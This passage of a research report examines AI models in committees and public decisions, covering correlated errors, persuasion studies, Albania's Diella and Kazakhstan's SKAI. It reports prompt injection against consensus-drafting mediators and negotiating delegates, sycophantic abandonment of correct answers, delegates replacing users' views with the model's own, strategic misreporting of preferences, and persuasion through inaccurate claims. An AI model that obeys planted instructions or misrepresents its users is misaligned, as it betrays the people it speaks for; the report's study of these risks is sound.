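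The questions should also be new, and preferably come from a different source than the training material. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to detect deception with 250 computer-generated games of Avalon, in which two of five players secretly work against the rest. Their best version beat GPT-5.6 Sol and matched Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 generated games it had not seen. Those games came from the same process as the training games, so a model could do well by learning patterns specific to that process. The researchers therefore also tested the models on 20 games played by people. Every trained version did better than the untrained model on these games, which is better evidence that the training taught something about deception.

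The experimenter should leave some kinds of influence out of the training, as Mohsin and colleagues did. A planning department might train its model on messages from insistent residents and false experts, then test it on compliments, hardship stories and planted web pages. Each test needs a version in which the model ought to change its answer, such as a flattering letter that also points out a real error in the measurements.

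## How individual susceptibility changes group decisions

Suppose an eleven-member committee decides a council's planning cases by majority vote. A misleading letter does harm only if it sways at least six members in the same case. The risk therefore depends on both how easily each member is swayed and whether members tend to be swayed together. A committee whose members are individually harder to sway can be easier to mislead if the same letters tend to sway most of them.

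### When members give way together

Suppose that the letter sways each of eleven people with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that it sways a majority is

P = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(11 − *k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of eleven. This comes to about 1.2%. Now replace the people with eleven copies of one model that share a weakness, which a letter triggers 5% of the time. Whenever that happens, all eleven copies give way.

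| Committee | Members swayed, on average | Chance of a swayed majority |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven people, 20% each, independent | 2.2 | 1.2% |
| Eleven copies, 5% each, one shared weakness | 0.55 | 5% |
| Eleven models, 5% each, independent | 0.55 | 0.0006% |

Each copy is four times as hard to sway as a person, yet the letter captures a committee of copies about four times as often as a committee of people. If the copies were independent, their committee would be almost impossible to capture.

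The French mathematician Condorcet explained the value of independence in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. It concerns an odd number of voters who choose by majority between a right and a wrong option, each independently right with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

To see why, add two voters to a committee of 2*m* + 1. They can change the result only if it depended on a single vote. They turn a wrong decision into a right one if both of them are right, and a right decision into a wrong one if both are wrong. Subtracting the second chance from the first gives

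gain = C(2*m* + 1, *m*) × (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*m* + 1) × (2*p* − 1),

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. With *p* at 80%, one person is right 80% of the time, a committee of three 89.6% and a committee of eleven 98.8%. Below one half the gain is negative, so each added pair makes the committee worse. Adding copies that always agree changes nothing, because eleven of them are right exactly as often as one.

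Most real committees fall between full independence and complete agreement. Suppose the eleven models respond alike in a share *s* of cases and independently in the rest. The chance that a majority of them is swayed is then about 5% × *s*, which exceeds the 1.2% chance for people once *s* is above about 23%.

People aren't fully independent either, since they read the same newspapers and, as Asch showed, often follow a majority. If the eleven people responded alike in just 20% of cases, the letter would sway their committee about 5% of the time, as often as it sways the eleven copies. The case against a committee of copies therefore assumes that people are much more independent of each other than copies are. That is plausible, but council members will become less independent if they discuss the letter before voting. The experiments on groups of models suggest that discussion has the same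 effect on them.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A council could try to make its members more independent by using models from several developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how different such models are, using the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from HuggingFace's public leaderboard and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from the Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

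Pairs of models agreed 42% of the time on HuggingFace, where random picking would give 13%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where it would give 33%. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. A council made up of the best model from each company may therefore have less variety than expected.

Random picking is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might choose them too. No people answered the questions in this study. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This is some evidence that models are less varied than people.

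*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 of them agreed on six more, but at least some of this agreement arose because the questions were flawed.

Newer models still make the same mistakes as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

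If fifteen models were each right 70% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. Shared errors probably explain much of the shortfall, but counting weak models' votes the same as strong ones' may also have contributed.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgements affect the people being judged. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank 60 applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the difference is justified, because the firms were all filling the same job and an unsuitable applicant should fail everywhere. But an applicant whom one model misjudged would also have had trouble getting a different answer from another. A resident who appealed one model's planning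 decision to a second model might have the same problem.

Nobody tried to influence the models in any of these tests. Two models could make the same factual errors and still be swayed by different letters. A council would need to know how often a letter that sways one model also sways another, and shared errors on exam questions are only a rough guide to that.

### Repeated attempts

A weakness that rarely shows can still matter if someone can keep trying. If a message works once in 200 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

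1 − (1 − 1/200)^*k*.

If each attempt to persuade independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% for ten attempts, 50% for 139 and 63% for 200. A councillor receiving repeated letters would become suspicious long before the 200th, but a model that starts each case in a new conversation has no memory of the earlier attempts.

The attempts may not be independent, which would lower the chance of success. Suppose that half of all models never give way to messages of this kind and the other half give way once in 100 attempts. The average is still one in 200, but someone who doesn't know which kind of model they face has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

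The damage a persuasive message can do depends on why it worked. Models generate text partly at random, so every message might have a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding on each run. In that case, a message that has just worked would almost certainly fail on the next copy. But if one message in 200 works every time, whoever finds it can sway all eleven copies at once.

Many messages probably fall somewhere in between. If copies respond independently, a message that sways a single copy 30% of the time sways a majority of eleven only 8% of the time, while one that sways a single copy 60% of the time sways a majority 75% of the time. As the jury theorem implies, voting makes the committee harder to sway than a single copy when the message usually fails, and easier to sway when it usually works.

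Updating a model can also stop a known persuasive message from working, although it may introduce new weaknesses. A council could limit how often each resident may submit a case, but if 200 residents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63%, and that person can tell the others what worked.

Mixing models helps more, provided their weaknesses differ. Suppose three models decide by majority, and each message has a 1 in 200 chance of persuading each model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 200 messages persuades a majority is about 1.5%, down from 63% for three identical models. If the three models responded alike to a tenth of the messages, it would be about 11%.

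### A member that never moves

Now put one model on a committee with ten people, and suppose that nothing they say changes its position. If each person moves a share *w* of the way towards the model in every round of discussion, then

gap after *t* rounds = (1 − *w*)^*t* × gap at the start.

With *w* at 20%, about half the gap remains after three rounds and about 11% (0.8^10) after ten. Because the model never moves, the people converge on its position. If it also moved 20% of the way towards their average in each round, they would meet halfway. A group of a hundred would still converge on the model's position, and so would people who also listened to each other, because their average would still move towards the model each round.

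No one has to influence the model for this to happen, since any lean it already had would spread to the others in the same way. The calculation does assume that people keep moving by the same proportion and never drift back. If each person also moved a share *d* of the way back towards their original view in each round, the gap would settle at

*d*/(*w* + *d*)

of its original size. With *w* at 20% and *d* at 10%, a third of the gap would remain however long the discussion lasted.

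### How far AI systems move people

Older studies suggest that an AI member of a group would persuade people about as much as a human member would. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations between models and humans (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

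The studies behind that average differ greatly. More than half of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and the models ranged from GPT-3 (2020) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The average is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do in a discussion.

One of the seven studies was an earlier version of an experiment described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026). People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The table shows how often the quiz takers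 were right.

| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. With equal numbers of honest and misleading arguments, the human persuaders would have left average accuracy unchanged, while Claude would have lowered it by about 1.5 points. A second model, DeepSeek V3 (2024), was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, but it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers.

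The quiz results also cast doubt on the idea that people keep shifting their views by the same proportion. Claude's success rate started about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders' rate and fell by about one point with each question, while theirs stayed level. Most of the fall came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers saw through one of its false arguments, they followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. People seem to learn to discount an adviser that misleads them, at least when they can recognise some of its errors.

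Current models have a clearer lead over human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026, against several groups of people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. All shifts below are relative to people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

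| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised average charity donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) likewise found that seven recent models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

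These results suggest that a shift of 20% per round is possible in a single conversation. The models' average shift of about 13 points is roughly 21% of the distance for someone who starts at 40 and hears arguments for a position at 100. Views about candidates may move less. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4o. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten.

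The effects also faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was undetectable. For the person who started at 40, 1.9 points is 3% of the distance. A committee that holds ten rounds of discussion in one afternoon could therefore move much further towards a model than one that meets twice a year. But nobody in the study had ten conversations with the same model about the same policy, and the quiz results suggest that later rounds might move people less.

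The models' lead seems to come mostly from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and this number predicted persuasion well across people and models.

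A chair who gives each member the same speaking time might therefore remove much of a model's advantage. But equal time would not ensure that the model's claims were true. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

### Whether people argue back

A model may also influence people more because they don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and his colleague Jung ran on everyday questions, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An unnamed language model argued against each participant's opinion. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI system and others thought they were talking to a person, but the model wrote all the replies.

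Participants who thought they faced an AI system disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino explains that arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. The participants saw little point in arguing with an AI system because they thought it couldn't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many said it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance.

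Three further results support this explanation. The AI label's advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI system could be persuaded, and also when they had the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message and couldn't reply.

The Stanford researchers Tormala and Lu offer another explanation. They found that people are more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Both explanations could be partly right, but Tormala and Lu's doesn't readily explain why AI's advantage would shrink when people have a goal of their own.

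Other evidence on labels is mixed. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates with GPT-4 (2023) in which people who believed they were facing an AI system shifted their opinions more. But the researchers had not assigned these beliefs at random, so people who had changed their minds may have been more likely to think their opponent was a machine. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study of conspiracy beliefs in which a model was equally persuasive whether it was labeled an AI system or a human expert, perhaps because people see as little point in arguing with an expert as with a machine.

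If Tomaino is right, committee members could argue less with a model just because they expect it never to change its position. Their colleagues would then hear fewer reasons to doubt it. But this expectation is often wrong, because many models abandon correct answers after one mild objection. A chair who knows this could tell the members, who might then argue with the model more.

However, people don't always move towards an AI system that disagrees with them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan study in which 482 Americans chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI response. Agreement made them more confident in their choice, but disagreement didn't significantly reduce their confidence. Participants read a single response rather than having a conversation, so the study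 doesn't directly test the effect of a group member that never changes its position. But if a committee reacted the same way, a model that sided with six members against four would make the six more confident and leave the four as confident as before.

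## AI systems already taking part in public decisions

The board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund includes an AI system, and Albania has made a chatbot a minister. Other systems draft joint statements for groups of people or take part in discussions on people's behalf. The researchers who wrote the instructions and chose the case files for the experiments with AI judges had no stake in who won, but a government that runs such a system often has a stake in what it decides.

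### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister and promised that public tenders, in which companies compete for state contracts, would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

A year later, Diella did not seem to be deciding any tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development, and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW in October 2025 that Diella was "just a chatbot". At that time the government had not disclosed Diella's training data, its code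 or who supervised it. Neither article mentions a test of Diella's resistance to influence.

AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. Anliker, a journalist for a Swiss newspaper, notes that the agency reports directly to the prime minister, Edi Rama. Albania's constitution allows only natural persons to be ministers, and the decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. It remains unclear who would answer for a particular decision, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken this question to the Constitutional Court.

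In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation of AKSHI. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director face charges, as do two owners of technology companies, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. These were still allegations in August 2026, when the investigation was continuing and prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing. The investigation is separate from a false story about Diella that, according to Tirana Times, pro-Kremlin websites had spread a few weeks before the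 announcement.

The allegations illustrate how people can rig a tender even if the evaluator can't take bribes. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

Nor would it be a defence against officials who choose the scoring rules to suit a favoured company. Suppose a bid's score is

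*w* × (points for quality) + (1 − *w*) × (points for price).

If company A gets 90 points for quality and 60 for price, and company B gets 70 and 85, company A wins whenever the weight for quality, *w*, is above 5/9, or about 56%. An official who favours A only has to set the weight at 60%, and Diella would then pick A even if it scored both bids perfectly.

### A board member in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's shares in companies in energy, mining, transport and communications. The fund's *First in the Region* (October 2025) presents an AI system called SKAI as a voting "digital independent member" of its board. The fund's *Board of Directors* dates SKAI's appointment to 26 September and lists it as one of eight members, but doesn't count it among the four independent directors.

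It is unclear how much SKAI's vote counts, if at all. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document that Kazakhstan's national railway company prepared in 2026, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", which leaves open whether it has a vote. The account of the "digital Board member" in Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* says that SKAI has taken part in six board meetings, but not whether it voted in any of them.

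Even with a full vote, SKAI would rarely affect the result. If each of the eight members has one vote and everyone attends, the most it could do is turn a four-to-three split among the seven people into a tie. The chairman, who is Kazakhstan's prime minister, would then decide if he had a casting vote.

SKAI may influence the board more through its advice than through its vote. It runs on AlemLLM, a Kazakh language model, and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents the fund has collected. Directors who don't have time to read all of this will depend on what SKAI selects from it. They may also challenge SKAI less than they would a colleague, as people did in Tomaino's experiments when they believed they were talking to an AI system.

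The board's duties include overseeing the fund's management, yet the fund develops SKAI and supplies the documents it reads. Unless someone outside management controls SKAI's instructions, managers could influence one of their own overseers without persuading it. The chairman of the management board also sits on the board of directors, but the other directors know that he represents management.

The fund stresses that SKAI runs in a closed environment, on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies it owns. This may protect SKAI from leaks and from messages sent by outsiders, but not from the people who run it. Under the fund's rules, a director with a conflict of interest doesn't vote on the matter concerned, but it isn't obvious how this rule applies to SKAI, which depends on Kazakhtelecom's computer, when the board discusses Kazakhtelecom. The fund's descriptions of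 SKAI don't address this or mention any test of whether a misleading document could sway it.

### Mediators that draft a group's statement

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, helps a group of people find a position they can share. According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), each participant writes an opinion, and a language model combines the opinions into a draft statement. The participants then criticise the draft, and the model revises it in response. In a large British study, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

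That comparison with people is direct, but it measures how much participants liked the statements, so it can't show whether the Habermas Machine is harder to influence than a human mediator. A mediator who gave too much weight to the most forceful participant could still write statements that most of the group liked.

In a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues consider whether AI mediation can make it easier to hold a discussion that includes many people, is of high quality and gives everyone equal influence. The political scientist James Fishkin calls the difficulty of achieving all three a trilemma. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still need time to write them and read the drafts.

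A participant may also try to manipulate the AI mediator. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from a 2023 British group discussion experiment to simulate prompt injection against models that draft consensus statements. The injected text was meant to promote one view, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Its success depended on its rhetoric and on how the group's opinions were divided.

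Gudiño-Rosero reports that reasoning made the drafting models more robust. The defence he studied also detects injected instructions and converts each opinion into a structured record before drafting begins. That record may leave out some of a participant's reasons. The defence protects the mediator only from participants, since whoever runs the system still writes the drafting instructions.

### Delegates that speak for absent people

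Mediators still need people to take part in discussions, but Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues describe in their May 2026 paper, lets an AI agent take a person's place. The agent first interviews its user and records the user's views in a text file that serves as its memory. It then joins discussions, either at the user's request or on its own at regular intervals, if it judges that it knows enough about the user's views.

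In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion for its user and ranks statements that might become the group's position. It can also propose one. The website combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer one to the other. If one statement beats every other, it wins.

Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and they get a weekly email request to check something their agent has done. By the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. But of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Perhaps the agents usually got their users' views right, or perhaps few users looked. Low and colleagues could find out by asking a random sample of users to review their agents' opinions.

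Some evidence suggests that the agents misrepresented people. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer records of users' views didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

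Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own views may have replaced those of the users. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. If they are right, agreement among 50 agents may reflect the views of one model more than those of 50 people.

The evaluation covered how well Habermolt represents people, combines their views and handles corrections, but not how well it withstands manipulation. Because every agent can read all the opinions in a discussion, an attacker could reach all of them by hiding an instruction in one opinion.

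AI delegates in other settings do sometimes follow planted instructions. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open models from 2025 and 2026 bargain on behalf of a simulated person. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, the models followed it in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

### Predicting how citizens would vote

A digital twin of a voter is a model that predicts what that person would choose. Gudiño-Rosero tested the idea with volunteers in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers saw pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 policies in the two main candidates' programmes, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers trained six models released by 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on some of these choices and had them predict the rest.

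The models predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumes people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of real answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. So the models learned something beyond party loyalty, but the party rule is easy to beat. A harder standard would be how often people repeat their own choices when asked again, since a model can't be expected to do much better than that.

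More recently, Gudiño-Rosero extended the idea to political parties, building agents from the records of Swiss members of parliament and having agents from the same party deliberate. The aim was to see whether their joint statements covered a wider range of views than the party's official communications.

Average accuracy isn't enough to judge whether twins could vote for people, because it matters whose votes they get wrong. Suppose 520 of 1,000 citizens support a measure and 480 oppose it. If the twins are right about 85% of each group, they cast

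0.85 × 520 + 0.15 × 480 = 514

votes in favour, and the measure passes, as it should. Now suppose they are right about 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents. They cast

0.80 × 520 + 0.10 × 480 = 464

votes in favour, and the measure fails, although the twins are still right about 85% of citizens overall.

Low and colleagues, following Jarrett and colleagues, call a digital representative faithful if it leads to the same collective outcome as the person would have. By that standard, the second set of twins in this example fails, even though most citizens would have no complaint about their own twin. Gudiño-Rosero's comparison with the party rule doesn't show how accuracy varied between groups. Twins may well do worst for people with unusual combinations of views, because a model with little information about someone is likely to predict typical views. Researchers should therefore report accuracy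 separately for supporters and opponents of each measure, and for groups such as rural or older voters.

### Whether model voters misreport preferences

A delegate that knows what its user wants might still get its user a better result by voting for something else. Suppose four people have voted, two for A and two for B, and ties go to A. The fifth voter prefers C, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A wins, but a vote for B makes B win, which the voter prefers to A winning.

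Voting theorists call this strategic voting, and no ordinary voting rule prevents it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any rule that always picks one winner without using chance, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, provided at least three options can win and no single voter decides every result. The theorem also applies to Habermolt, where agents rank statements that may include their own, so an agent could gain by ranking a strong rival too low.

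*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether models misreport their preferences when doing so would help them. The test consists of 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. The model can gain by misreporting in only half of them. It sees its assigned preferences and everyone else's votes, and a program checks every ballot it could have cast to find which would have served it best.

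The researchers published the test without results for any language model, so it doesn't yet show whether models vote strategically. In elections where a voter could gain by misreporting their preferences, filling in a ballot at random would get them a better result than voting honestly 22% of the time on average. Under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round, the rate is 30%. A model that succeeded in a quarter of those instant-runoff elections would be doing slightly worse than chance.

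The test also uses four sets of instructions. One asks for an honest vote, another asks for the best obtainable winner, a third stresses the value of honesty, and the fourth casts the model as an expert looking for the best ballot. A model that misreports when told to get the best winner is doing as it was told, but misreporting after being asked to vote honestly is a more serious problem for a delegate, because its user can no longer rely on it to follow instructions.

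### Control by owners and operators

An applicant has to persuade a model, but the operator can instruct it, so resistance to persuasion is little protection against anyone who can give it instructions. In Chun and Elkins's experiments, one line telling the models to approve regardless changed far more decisions than the hardship stories did.

An instruction to a model can affect the outcome without naming a winner. Low and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a model from late 2025, write three consensus statements for each of ten Habermolt discussions, using the same opinions but a different prompt each time. The basic prompt asked for a position that the majority would endorse. They also tested the statements that Habermolt's agents had chosen by ranking. Two other models judged whether each agent would prefer a statement to the one from the basic prompt, and rated how ready the statement was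 to put into practice. The table lists GPT-5.4-mini's results first and Claude Haiku 4.5's second.

| How the statement was written | Preferred to the basic version | Ready to put into practice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | – | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Prompt asking for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Prompt asking for the strongest position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Habermolt's own procedure | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

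Asking for specifics roughly doubled the practicality rating. An operator who wanted a group's statement to commit nobody to anything could leave out that request, and participants would see only a vague but agreeable text. Low and colleagues conclude that agents don't recognise the more specific statements as their own, but only GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts support this. In Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, agents preferred the specific version 87% of the time, and nobody asked the users themselves.

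An operator can also change a system's recommendation by choosing what it reads, without altering its instructions. Suppose a board is considering a project that is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and has ten independent reports on it, four favourable and six unfavourable. If a favourable report is twice as likely for a sound project as for an unsound one, and an unfavourable report is twice as likely for an unsound project, the odds that the project is sound are 2^(4 − 6), or 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the model receives only the four favourable reports and treats them as the complete set, the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The model weighs the reports it receives correctly and relies on no false statement in them, but it recommends a project that is probably unsound.

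Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by another team, also led by a researcher named Yang, in which models' votes depended on the voting method, the order of the options and the character the model was playing. Whoever prepares the ballot may therefore influence a model's vote, as they may with people.

Human officials also depend on superiors for instructions and on staff for information, but they can refuse an improper order, resign or tell a journalist, and they can call someone who knows more if a file looks suspiciously one-sided. A model may also refuse, as Claude Haiku 4.5 largely did when told to approve regardless, but its operator can replace it with a more compliant one. The operator can also affect every later case by changing the instructions once, whereas a minister who wanted the same result from 50 officials would have to give the order to all of them, and any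 of them could disclose it.

IntelliNews reports that Albania's government has promised to make Diella's decisions auditable. An auditor who saw only the decisions would miss a change in the scoring weights, because every bid would be scored correctly under the new weights. The auditor would also need a dated record of the instructions, documents and model version behind each decision, kept by someone other than the operator. The auditor could then rerun old tenders under the new instructions and see which winners change. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, wants a named person to be legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and that person would need the same record to explain why a company lost.

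## Whether resistance to persuasion makes a participant impartial

Suppose two officials have the same knowledge and opinions and decide planning cases by the same rules, but only one of them decides differently when an applicant cries. The other is more impartial, because impartiality means deciding by the considerations that ought to count, with no favour to any party. Irrelevant things often sway people and sometimes sway language models less, so a model might seem likely to decide more impartially than a person. Coan and Surden (2025) trace the wish to take human subjectivity out of judging back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden, 2024) describes the strongest versions of this wish, in which a machine would apply the law without any personal or political bias.

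The comparison between the two officials works because they are alike in every other way, whereas a model differs from a person in many ways. Models are also harder to sway than people only by some kinds of influence. They mostly ignored hardship stories when a rule settled the case, but many gave way to mild disagreement or a claim of expertise. The argument therefore applies to a given model only for the influences it has withstood in tests. Even a model that nobody can sway may favour one side from the start.

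### A steady judge who leans

Suppose a road scheme has damaged a resident's garden, and fair compensation is £20,000. Officials' awards for such damage average £22,000, with a spread (standard deviation) of £6,000. A model's awards average £25,000, with a spread of only £1,000. A common measure of error combines both faults:

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the gap between the average award and the fair one, and the variance is the square of the spread. In thousands of pounds, this gives:

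| Who sets the award | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| The model | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Average of twelve independent officials | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average of twelve answers from the model | 25 | 0.1 | 25.1 |

The model is more accurate than one official but much less accurate than the average of twelve. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one official to the next, but it can't remove an excess that all the model's answers share. Even the average of two officials' awards would have an error of 22, which is lower than the model's.

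The officials' advantage depends on how independent their errors are. If the correlation between any two officials' errors were above about 0.58, the average of twelve would be worse than the model. But if some officials favoured residents and others favoured the council, averaging would also cancel some of their bias.

A steady judge also treats similar people alike. If two residents with identical damage went to different officials, their awards would differ by about £6,800 on average, compared with £1,100 if the model decided both cases. Katz and Zamir found that models' legal decisions varied far less than people's. They consider this consistency generally good, though it has drawbacks.

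A steady bias is easier to correct, too. If the council knew that the model always awarded £5,000 too much, it could subtract that amount and cut the error from 26 to 1. But the council needs test cases in which it knows the fair award to discover the bias. Political and moral disputes have no agreed answers, which is one reason researchers disagree about how biased models are.

### Political leanings

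Most studies that give models political questionnaires place them on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025), on questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. On the 500 questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

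Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that such questionnaires partly measure sycophancy. When they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time, even when the user had given no political identity. Some models may have read the opening words as a request to answer like a conservative. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right. But a model that starts further left also has further to move, and the researchers tested only six models. Either way, an official who mentioned their own politics could change such a model's answer, so the model would lean politically and still be easy to persuade.

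A model can score near the political centre without being balanced. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families (2025) the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. They used 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of wording, format and other conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the scores depended considerably on the language, the instructions and the answer format. Under this design, random answers average out to the exact centre. The smallest models scored near the centre, perhaps only because their answers depended little on what the statements said. A council that picked the most central model could therefore pick the one that understood the questions least.

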